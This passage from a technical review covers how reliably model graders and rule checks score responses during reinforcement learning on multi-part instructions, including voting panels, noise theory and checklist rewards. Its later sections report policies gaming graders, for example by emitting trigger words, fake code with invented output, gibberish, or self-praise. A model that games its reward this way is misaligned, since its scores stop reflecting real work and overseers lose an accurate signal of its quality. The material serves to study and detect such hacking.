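| Rule checks | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, together | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B, separately | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, together | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
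| Qwen3-32B, separately | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, together | 71.5 | 9.2 | 71.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, separately | 74.5 | 29.6 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

Precision makes the weaker graders look better than they are. When judging requirements together, Qwen2.5-32B caught only about one violation in ten but still had a precision above 71%. If it rarely rejected good responses, about 70% of the responses must have complied. A grader that passed everything would then have had a precision of about 70%, so Qwen3-32B's precision of 74.5% on soft requirements is poor.

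Judging each requirement separately raised recall for every model, and the weaker models gained most. Qwen3-32B caught 54.7% of soft violations, up from 20.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 74.5%, up from 63.8%. On soft requirements, going from judging one requirement at a time to judging two together lowered precision by 2.5 points and recall by 5.6, and both kept falling as the list grew. Zeng and colleagues suspect some form of bias when a model judges several requirements at once. A response that meets five out of six requirements looks good overall, but the grader still has to fail it on the sixth.

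The rule checks missed almost one in five violating responses, so Zeng and colleagues' figures don't quite support their description of the checks as a near-perfect ground truth. The *CAPITU* audit found no false passes. Both audits were small, and they used different checks and languages, so neither establishes how often exact checks err in general. On hard requirements, the rules still beat every model in the table on both measures.

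### Newer graders

A test with newer graders gave nearly the opposite result. For *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models check one requirement at a time. They paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write two answers to each pair, one meant to meet the requirement and one meant to violate it. The four graders (GPT-oss-120B, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Qwen3-235B) caught 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but rejected 8.9% to 15.1% of the compliant answers.

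The graders were larger than most in Zeng and colleagues' test, but the material was also easier. An answer written to break a rule usually breaks it obviously, while a policy in training tends to produce near misses. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed subjective requirements, on which graders tend to disagree. The number of false fails may be overstated, because people checked only some of the answers, and a few that were meant to comply may not have.

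False fails still matter with long checklists, because they accumulate. GPT-oss-120B accepted 88.3% of compliant answers. If its errors were independent, a perfect response to an instruction with six requirements would get six passes only 47% of the time:

$$0.883^6 \approx 0.47$$

Judging each requirement separately catches more violations but gives the grader more chances to reject a good response. One wrong rejection removes the whole of an all-or-nothing reward, while a fractional reward would fall by only about 12% on average.

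In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested graders on ordinary mistakes. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 141 instructions, because stronger models would have made too few errors. People then labelled each of the 653 requirements "yes", "partial" or "no". For example, one instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", but the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree."

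The most accurate of the seven graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label on 85.8% of requirements. But 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", so a grader that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and gives the three labels equal weight. Always answering "yes" would earn a macro-F1 of about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.637, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.616.

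The graders had the most trouble with "partial" cases, which they usually marked "yes". Zeng and colleagues found the same leniency in weaker models. If the designers count partial compliance as failure, a binary reward would turn each of these errors into a false pass.

Longer lists of requirements did not make verdicts less consistent in *MCJudgeBench*. Lee and colleagues ran each grader five times on the same material, and most graders changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two requirements. This doesn't contradict the decline that Zeng and colleagues measured, because a grader can be consistently wrong.

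Two other comparisons with human labels suggest that model graders do better on narrow questions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, GPT-4o-mini judged one requirement per prompt on 250 responses. Its agreement with one of the two human annotators was 0.82, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three annotators on 200 logs of coding agents at work. The models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a certain file. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log, which requires tracking every action.

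Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which the share of wrong answers a grader caught on reasoning problems fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A grader tested on an early version of the policy may therefore miss a larger share of the policy's mistakes later in training.

### The cost of judging separately

The prompts in the VERIF training data have 6.2 requirements on average, and the policy writes 16 responses to each. If a model grader judges every requirement separately, one prompt takes

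$$6.2 \times 16 \approx 99$$

grader calls, against 16 if it judges each response once. Sending the hard requirements to code reduces the 99 to about 77, because roughly 78% of the requirements are soft.

Even the method that needs fewer calls, which Peng and colleagues used for the soft requirements, is slow. A batch of 32 prompts needed 512 calls, which took QwQ-32B about 180 seconds on eight H800 processors. Grading took up roughly 80% of each training step. Judging every requirement in a separate call would take nearly 3,200 calls for the same batch, though the time might not increase proportionally because each call would have less to judge.

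Lee and colleagues used a format between the two, in which graders received the whole list in one call and returned a label for every requirement. This keeps the number of calls at 16 and still shows which requirement failed, but the grader again has to judge all the requirements at once.

Another option is to limit each training instruction to at most one soft requirement, so that there is no difference between judging soft requirements together and judging them separately. When Zeng and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter policy, a training step took 8.2 minutes, compared with 19.6 minutes for the original mixture of requirements.

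### Reasoning first, and smaller graders

Models usually grade better when they reason before giving a verdict. In the pilot test by Peng and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size but doesn't reason at length. The gap was 11.8 points on hard requirements but only 2.8 on soft ones, so the reasoning may have helped mostly with counting. However, the models also differ in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

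Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in four models. With reasoning on, macro-F1 rose by between 0.018 and 0.051 for all four, but the verdicts of three became less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 2.9% of requirements without reasoning and 14.1% with it. In the *SEQUOR* test, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B rejected 11.9% of compliant answers, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary version, and caught slightly more violations.

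Long reasoning also makes QwQ-32B slow. To get a faster grader, Peng and colleagues collected about 130,000 complex instructions with responses from six models, had QwQ-32B judge each response, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the judgements. The small grader takes about 120 seconds per batch on one processor instead of eight, using a twelfth of the processor time. The evidence for its quality is indirect: a policy trained with it came closer to the results with QwQ-32B than one trained with the same small model before this extra training. A grader trained on another grader's judgements will probably repeat its mistakes. He and colleagues also fine-tuned a grader for their checklists.

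### Several votes from one grader

Another way to spend more computation is to ask the same grader several times and take the majority verdict. This helps if the grader is usually right and its errors are random. When it misses most violations, voting makes things worse. If Qwen3-32B had a 20.9% chance of catching any given violation, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least two of three attempts caught it would be

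$$0.209^3 + 3 \times 0.209^2 \times 0.791 \approx 0.11$$

With separate judging, a single attempt has a 54.7% chance of catching a violation. Taking the majority of three attempts would raise that only to 57%, with three times as many grader calls. Failing the response if any of the three attempts finds a violation would raise it to about 91%, but would also wrongly fail many more responses.

Votes from the same model are far from independent, because the model tends to repeat its errors. In Lee and colleagues' five runs, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave the same label every time on 85% of requirements, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did so on 97%. For those requirements, a majority vote gives the same label as a single run.

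### Panels of different graders

A panel of models from different developers should make more varied errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models answered questions about what follows from, or best explains, a short text, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

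To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

In the first dataset, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

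The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Mixing models from different developers didn't help much, since the most strongly correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly changed the result.

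Kohli found a similar correlation on a fourth dataset, where the judges chose the better of two responses, but didn't test checks of separate requirements. The errors there might overlap less. Still, the leniency towards partial compliance that Lee and colleagues found in most of their graders is the kind of shared error that a majority vote can't correct. (Using the best single judge has its own difficulty, because finding out which one is best takes labelled examples.)

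Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical checklists with five different graders, one per run. Each grader read the whole checklist and gave one rating. Only the grader differed between runs, and the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. They also trained the model with a panel, averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. That model scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by training with each of the two graders alone.

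Two changes made a panel of graders useful. The first weights each grader by its confidence. The method uses the probabilities that a grader assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 to compute the mean and variance of its rating, then gives the grader a weight of 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one grader assigns 90% to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5, while another assigns 50% each to 2 and 4. Their mean ratings are 4.1 and 3.0 and their weights are 0.92 and 0.50, so the weighted average is 3.7, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

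The second change drops responses on which the graders disagree by more than a set share of the scale. On the medical data the limit was 30%, or 1.2 rating points, so the response in the example would be kept. A dropped response gets the average reward of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero. With both changes, a panel of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single grader. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain from 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant.

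These scores measure the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the panel's verdicts are. The result also seems sensitive to the limit. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, on a subset of HealthBench, the score was 0.330 with a limit of 30%, 0.273 with a limit of 35%, and 0.314 when nothing was dropped. The 30% limit removed about 5% of responses and the 35% limit about 2%. Because that difference is small, the large gap in scores may partly be chance variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also warn that one grader sometimes catches a serious fault that the other misses, and dropping disagreements discards those responses.

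## Which grading errors does training tolerate, and which does it learn to exploit?

Training tolerates many random grading errors, because they mostly slow learning without changing what the policy learns. It is much less tolerant of false passes that depend on a feature of the text, since the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi draw this conclusion in their survey, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

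### Random errors shrink the signal

Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of violating responses that the grader passes, and *b* the false-fail rate, the share of compliant responses that it rejects. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a compliant response earns 1 − *b* on average and a violating one earns *a*. The difference between them is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1.

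GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward. If a share *s* of the responses comply, the mean is *a* + *Js* on average, which leaves

$$\text{compliant: } (1-b) - (a + Js) = J(1-s) \qquad \text{violating: } a - (a + Js) = -Js$$

A perfect grader would give 1 − *s* and −*s*, so random errors multiply both by *J*.

The sign of *J* sets the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition between good and bad kinds of response. When *J* is positive, the good responses take over, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. When *J* is zero, both kinds pass equally often and the policy only drifts. When *J* is negative, bad responses pass more often than good ones and training makes the policy worse. For the product announcement, a programming error could invert the check for the banned word "new". The check would then pass only texts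 that contain the word, and its *J* would be −1.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python while randomly corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when *J* was below zero.

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The lower rows of this table follow from those rates.

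| | Rule check | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, *a* | 0% | 33.6% |
| False fails, *b* | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| *J* | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Training steps needed, estimated as 1/*J* | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Signal after GRPO's division, half the responses correct | 90% | 51% |
| Signal after GRPO's division, one in ten correct | 94% | 31% |

The last two rows compare the gap in advantage between good and bad responses with the gap under a perfect grader. Both rows include the division by the standard deviation, which is √(*q*(1 − *q*)) for a mean reward of *q* = *a* + *Js*. On a hard prompt with a perfect grader, nearly all rewards are zero and the division magnifies a rare success. A model grader that passes a third of the wrong answers keeps the standard deviation high, so a rare success gets much less weight. This may be why false passes did more damage than false fails in the Python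 experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 20.8% with clean verdicts. At a *J* of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes.

### Does more training make up for the noise?

Rad and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as "rate, not fate", meaning that training still reaches the same final accuracy when *J* is positive, but takes longer. In their model, the delay isn't a constant factor. If the grader never rejects a good response, the share of bad responses eventually falls as 1/*t*² after *t* steps, but with any false fails it falls only as 1/*t*.

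Experiments partly support the slogan. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the claim with two small Qwen models on school mathematics. Sampling many more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap between training on noisy verdicts and training on clean ones. However, the theory calls for longer training, which is a different use of computation. The prediction also changes when training penalizes drift from the reference model. Gupta and Joshi point out that the policy then settles at a level that depends on *J*, so longer training need not close the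 gap.

Another approach is to correct the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the grader passes bad responses and fails good ones, then adjusts the learning signal to remove the resulting bias. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models. Nobody has tested the method against errors that the policy can learn to trigger. It assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is actually correct, which would not hold in that case.

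### Random errors on instructions

Each requirement has its own *J*, and under the fractional reward for *n* requirements, meeting requirement *j* adds *J<sub>j</sub>*/*n* to the expected reward. A perfect grader would add 1/*n*. Zeng and colleagues' detection rates give a rough idea of how much *J* varies. If we generously assume that their graders never rejected a compliant response, rule checks would have a *J* of 0.81 on hard requirements. Qwen3-32B would have a *J* of 0.55 on soft requirements when judging them separately and 0.21 when judging them together. With graders like these, meeting the announcement's word limit would add much more to the expected reward than keeping its tone formal.

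Under the all-or-nothing reward, false fails accumulate instead. If GPT-oss-120B's errors were independent, it would pass a perfect response to six requirements only 47% of the time and a response with one violation about 1% of the time. *J*, the difference between these rates, would be about 0.46, so the policy would learn at roughly half speed but in the right direction.

Zeng and colleagues also tested random errors in training that used only hard requirements. With probability *p*, they set the reward to 1 regardless of the checks' results, which multiplies *J* by 1 − *p*. Performance did not fall for *p* up to 10%, and it rose slightly on IFEval. Above 10%, performance fell as *p* increased.

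They suggest that rare forced passes usually preserve the ranking within a group, and that an occasional undeserved reward may encourage the policy to explore. The second explanation is more speculative, but the first fits the arithmetic. 10% noise removes only a tenth of the signal, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss that small.

Zeng and colleagues then converted the model grader's missed violations into an equivalent *p*. At equal noise levels, policies trained on hard, soft and mixed requirements scored nearly the same on IFEval, within half a point of each other at a *p* of 50%. However, the conversion treats the grader's misses as random, like forced passes, whereas a model grader probably misses violations more often in some kinds of text than in others.

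### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose the check that the announcement avoids "new" passes "newest". If few announcements use "newest", the false-pass rate is low and *J* is close to 1. But an announcement with "newest" earns the same reward as one that avoids the word. If announcements with "newest" are easier to write, or if a grader for another requirement scores them higher, training will make them more common and the false-pass rate will rise.

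In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and systematic if it also depends on the query or the response. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the right answer, and added one kind of error at a time to the grader. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

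| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
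| Passes any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords work the same way, but the policy learned a different habit from each. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start of its response and usually went on to solve the problem. Soon almost every response passed, so the groups stopped providing a training signal and learning stalled. With "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and the reward reinforced that habit until the policy could hardly do addition.

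Egashira and colleagues computed each trigger's *conditional advantage* to predict its effect on training. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect grader. They then did about 50 more training runs, each with a different three-word trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

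How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a pass half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but Egashira and colleagues compute that figure from true verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always passes, so once the policy is right more than half the time, solving the problem earns more reward on average than using the trigger.

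Systematic false fails did much less harm. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both improved at arithmetic. A policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a false fail. For example, if a crude check mistook "renewable" for "new", the policy could stop using "renewable". It can't adapt this way on prompts where the grader rejects every response, because no response earns a reward.

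A low error rate at the start of training did not guarantee that a grader was safe to train against. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot.

Using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

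Errors in real graders are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examines training in which the tests for short Python programs already let some wrong answers through. It reports that these false passes inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not grow over 800 steps, and that accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected.

### Rules and model graders in mathematics

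*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares graders in mathematics and shows that both kinds of error arise without anyone planting them. It first tests three rule-based graders that compare a final answer with a reference. An answer that passed was almost certainly right, but on average the rules rejected 14% of correct answers, for example because "3 hours" doesn't match "180 minutes". They rejected a larger share when a stronger model wrote the answers.

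Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hybrid grader, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. Average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, versus 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. More training did not close the gap. Whether the rules wrongly reject a correct answer depends on the answer's form, so the policy may receive very little reward on some problems no matter how often it solves them.

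Fine-tuning the small grader on labelled verdicts improved its results on a fixed test set but made it a worse source of reward. On the test set, it accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the share of its passes that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply while those from GPT-4o, which served as a trusted reference, fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the grader wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint before the collapse scored only 55.6%.

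During training, the policy did not hack the grader that hadn't been fine-tuned, even though that grader accepted 23.6% of the meaningless symbols that Huang and colleagues gave it as answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw. A third grader, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. It accepted almost none of the fake answers, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Reasoning improved accuracy in the previous section's tests, but the extra text may also give a misleading answer more chances to influence the grader.

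Part of this carries over to instructions. The bullet check in *CAPITU* that didn't match its prompt would wrongly withhold reward, just as a rule that rejects "180 minutes" does. Model graders are lenient towards partial compliance, much like the grader that accepted answers within 10% of the truth. If the resemblance holds, a policy would learn to meet soft requirements approximately and then stop improving.

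The gibberish trick applies less directly to multi-part instructions. In the hybrid mathematics grader, the model can overturn a fail from the rules. VERIF uses rules and a model to check different requirements, so the model can't overturn a fail for an announcement that lacks bullet points. However, VERIF averages the two results, so a text that fools the model would still earn half the reward even if it failed the rules. Mathematics graders can also compare an answer with a reference, but no reference settles whether a tone is formal.

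### Planting a known bias in the grader

To study hacking on open-ended tasks, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL. A model grader scores each response against a checklist, and a second one adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

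The policy trained on the sum, but the experimenters recorded the clean score separately to see when the two diverged. They tried four features on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (the VERIF training data) and HealthBench. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were a larger model that shared no weights with it.

The policy learned to exploit six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues counted each hack as starting at the step when the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

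| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did the task well. On both datasets, features with a higher ratio were exploited sooner, probably because ordinary learning was already making them more common. This agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for rare triggers, but the evidence is six runs of one small model. The remaining two biases, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, may have been too rare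 for the policy to find.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except for the format, which was also the hardest feature to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The hacked policies got worse at following instructions. On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, the model scored 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without a bias. It scored 27.3% after learning to exploit the words or the format, and 23.7% after learning to praise itself. But on Arena-Hard, which a model judges, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge also rewarded these habits.

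### Can anyone spot the hacking from the logs?

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect reward hacking. It reads the prompts, checklists, responses and total scores from a training log, but not the clean scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model may have learned, writes code to count how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which its use rose sharply.

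The agent found the hacking in all six runs. With its better underlying model, its estimate of when the hacking began differed from the reference by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 steps in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. General coding agents based on Claude Code also detected the hacking in all six runs but estimated its start less accurately. Monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed it in three runs, all on HealthBench, even with access to the score. A response that praises itself can look ordinary unless it is compared with the policy's earlier responses.

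This was a favourable test because each run had only one bias and the bonus was large. The comparison also covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead

A fixed test set measures a grader on one collection of responses, often written before training starts. Suppose a tone grader misses 2% of ordinary violations but misses every violation in a text that opens with a certain polite phrase, and it wrongly rejects 10% of compliant texts. As the phrase spreads among violating responses, its error rate changes:

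| Violating responses with the phrase | False-pass rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.00 |

A test with 200 violating responses from the original policy would contain about two with the phrase, and 13% of such tests would contain none, so the grader would look excellent. Training then changes which responses the policy writes, even though the grader still judges any given text the same way.

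*J* is also an average, so measuring it during training can still miss the problem. At 50%, *J* is still well above zero, even though a violating text with the phrase always passes and a compliant one passes only 90% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of medical checklists in which Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the requirements that a weak grader newly credited as training went on. The share of these that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

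Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false passes and false fails separately, on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. They also advise recording a trusted grader's reward alongside the one used for training, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The trusted grader can be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning graders learned to write responses that misled the reference grader.

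## When does a checklist beat a verdict on the whole response?

A checklist tends to give a better reward when the grader is unreliable at judging a whole response, provided the list matches what the user asked for. With a strong grader, the advantage can disappear. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained the same model with each kind of reward and worked out in theory when each should do better.

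### Writing the checklist

Training on written criteria goes back at least to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one set of principles to every prompt. Rule Based Rewards (2024) then used written rules directly as rewards for safety (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Meanwhile, benchmarks were splitting up individual instructions. InFoBench, for example, breaks each instruction into yes/no requirements and reports the share met. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes later methods that refine such lists by splitting coarse items and removing overlapping ones.

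In Soft-RLVR, Dash and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-R1 to write a checklist for each training instruction once, before training starts. They ask it for an exhaustive list of yes/no questions whose answers should all be yes if and only if the response is completely correct, and they tell it to leave out anything inessential. Most checklists have five to eight questions.

During training, the policy writes eight responses to each instruction. For each checklist item, a model grader receives the instruction, the response and that item's question, and answers yes or no. The response's reward is the fraction of answers that are yes.

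DeepSeek-R1 can write bad checklist items. Dash and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A question about whether the text is engaging would add a requirement that the user never set. If one question covered both Paris and the bullet count, a failing grade wouldn't show which requirement the response missed. And if no question covers the banned word, the policy gets no reward for avoiding it, however accurate the grader is.

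The checklist should come from the instruction, because a grader that starts from the response can overlook what is missing. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had models judge whether an answer covered everything in a reference text. On a dataset of ambiguous questions, graders that split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 points less accurate than graders that judged the answer as a whole. Graders that split the reference into claims and looked for each in the answer were 12 to 21 points more accurate than the whole-answer graders. The test favoured splitting the reference, since Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference's content.

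Dash and colleagues keep each list fixed throughout training, so the policy can't change the items it has to meet. When a policy writes its own list, it can choose a few trivial items, a risk that *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) tries to limit with an extra reward for the list's format. But once every response in a group meets an item on a fixed list, that item no longer affects the advantages. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) tries to avoid this saturation by rewarding a model for proposing new items. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to the items that best separate the candidate responses.

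### Strict success and partial credit

In Dash and colleagues' theory, the goal is full compliance, and partial credit is a departure from it. For a list of *K* items, the strict target is the all-or-nothing reward that a perfect grader would give, and the fractional target is the share of items that the response really meets. The gap Δ is the fractional target minus the strict target.

The gap between the strict and fractional targets is zero for a response that meets every item or none, and largest for one that misses a single item. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" A response that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements. Its strict target is 0 and its fractional target is 0.8, so the gap is 0.8.

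The advantage of a checklist is that it averages out some of the grader's noise. The variance of a yes/no verdict is at most 1/4. If the grader's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most

$$\frac{1}{4K}$$

which is 0.05 for five items. The disadvantage is that the average estimates the fractional target, so it gives a reward to responses that fail.

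Dash and colleagues compare the two rewards by the mean squared error of the update, measured against the update that the strict target would produce. For a failing response, the ideal reward is 0. A whole-response grader with a false-pass rate of *a* wrongly gives 1 that often, so the mean squared error of its reward is *a*. Let *a′* be the grader's false-pass rate on single items and *J′* its Youden's index on them, the measure from the previous section. The average checklist reward for a failing response is then *a′* + *J′*Δ. The checklist is guaranteed to be at least as close to the ideal if

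$$(a' + J'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le a$$

(The errors in the updates also contain a factor that depends on the policy, but it is the same for both rewards and cancels.)

Suppose the grader is right about each item 90% of the time, whether or not the response meets it. Then *a′* is 0.1 and *J′* is 0.8. For the book list without authors, the left side is

$$(0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8)^2 + \frac{1}{20} \approx 0.60$$

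The guarantee therefore holds only if the whole-response grader wrongly passes such responses at least about 60% of the time. For a response that meets one of the five items, the threshold is about 12%. The last column replaces the 1/(4*K*) bound with the actual variance, which is 0.018 in this example.

| Items met, of five | Average checklist reward | False-pass rate needed for the guarantee | False-pass rate needed with the actual variance |
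|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 39% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 12% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 6% | 3% |

Some graders are bad enough to meet the highest of these thresholds. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B passed 79% of the responses with soft violations when it judged all the requirements together. A longer checklist doesn't help with near misses, because a response that misses one item of ten earns more partial credit, which raises the required false-pass rate to about 70%.

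For a response that meets every requirement, the gap is zero, and the only condition is that the grader accepts compliant items at least as often as it accepts compliant responses. If both rates are 90%, the mean squared error falls from 0.10 with a single verdict to 0.028 with a five-item checklist.

The theory probably overstates the harm of partial credit. It counts any excess reward as an error, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same excess to every response in a group would have no effect. The theory also treats the strict target as ideal even when every response in a group fails and the target provides no training signal.

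### When errors come together

The variance bound assumes independent errors, which Dash and colleagues call an idealization. A fluent response might make a grader more lenient on every item, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, measured an average correlation of 0.264 between a judge's scores on separate criteria after accounting for other influences. If errors on checklist items were that strongly correlated, five items would count as about 2.4 independent ones under the formula Kohli applied to panels of judges.

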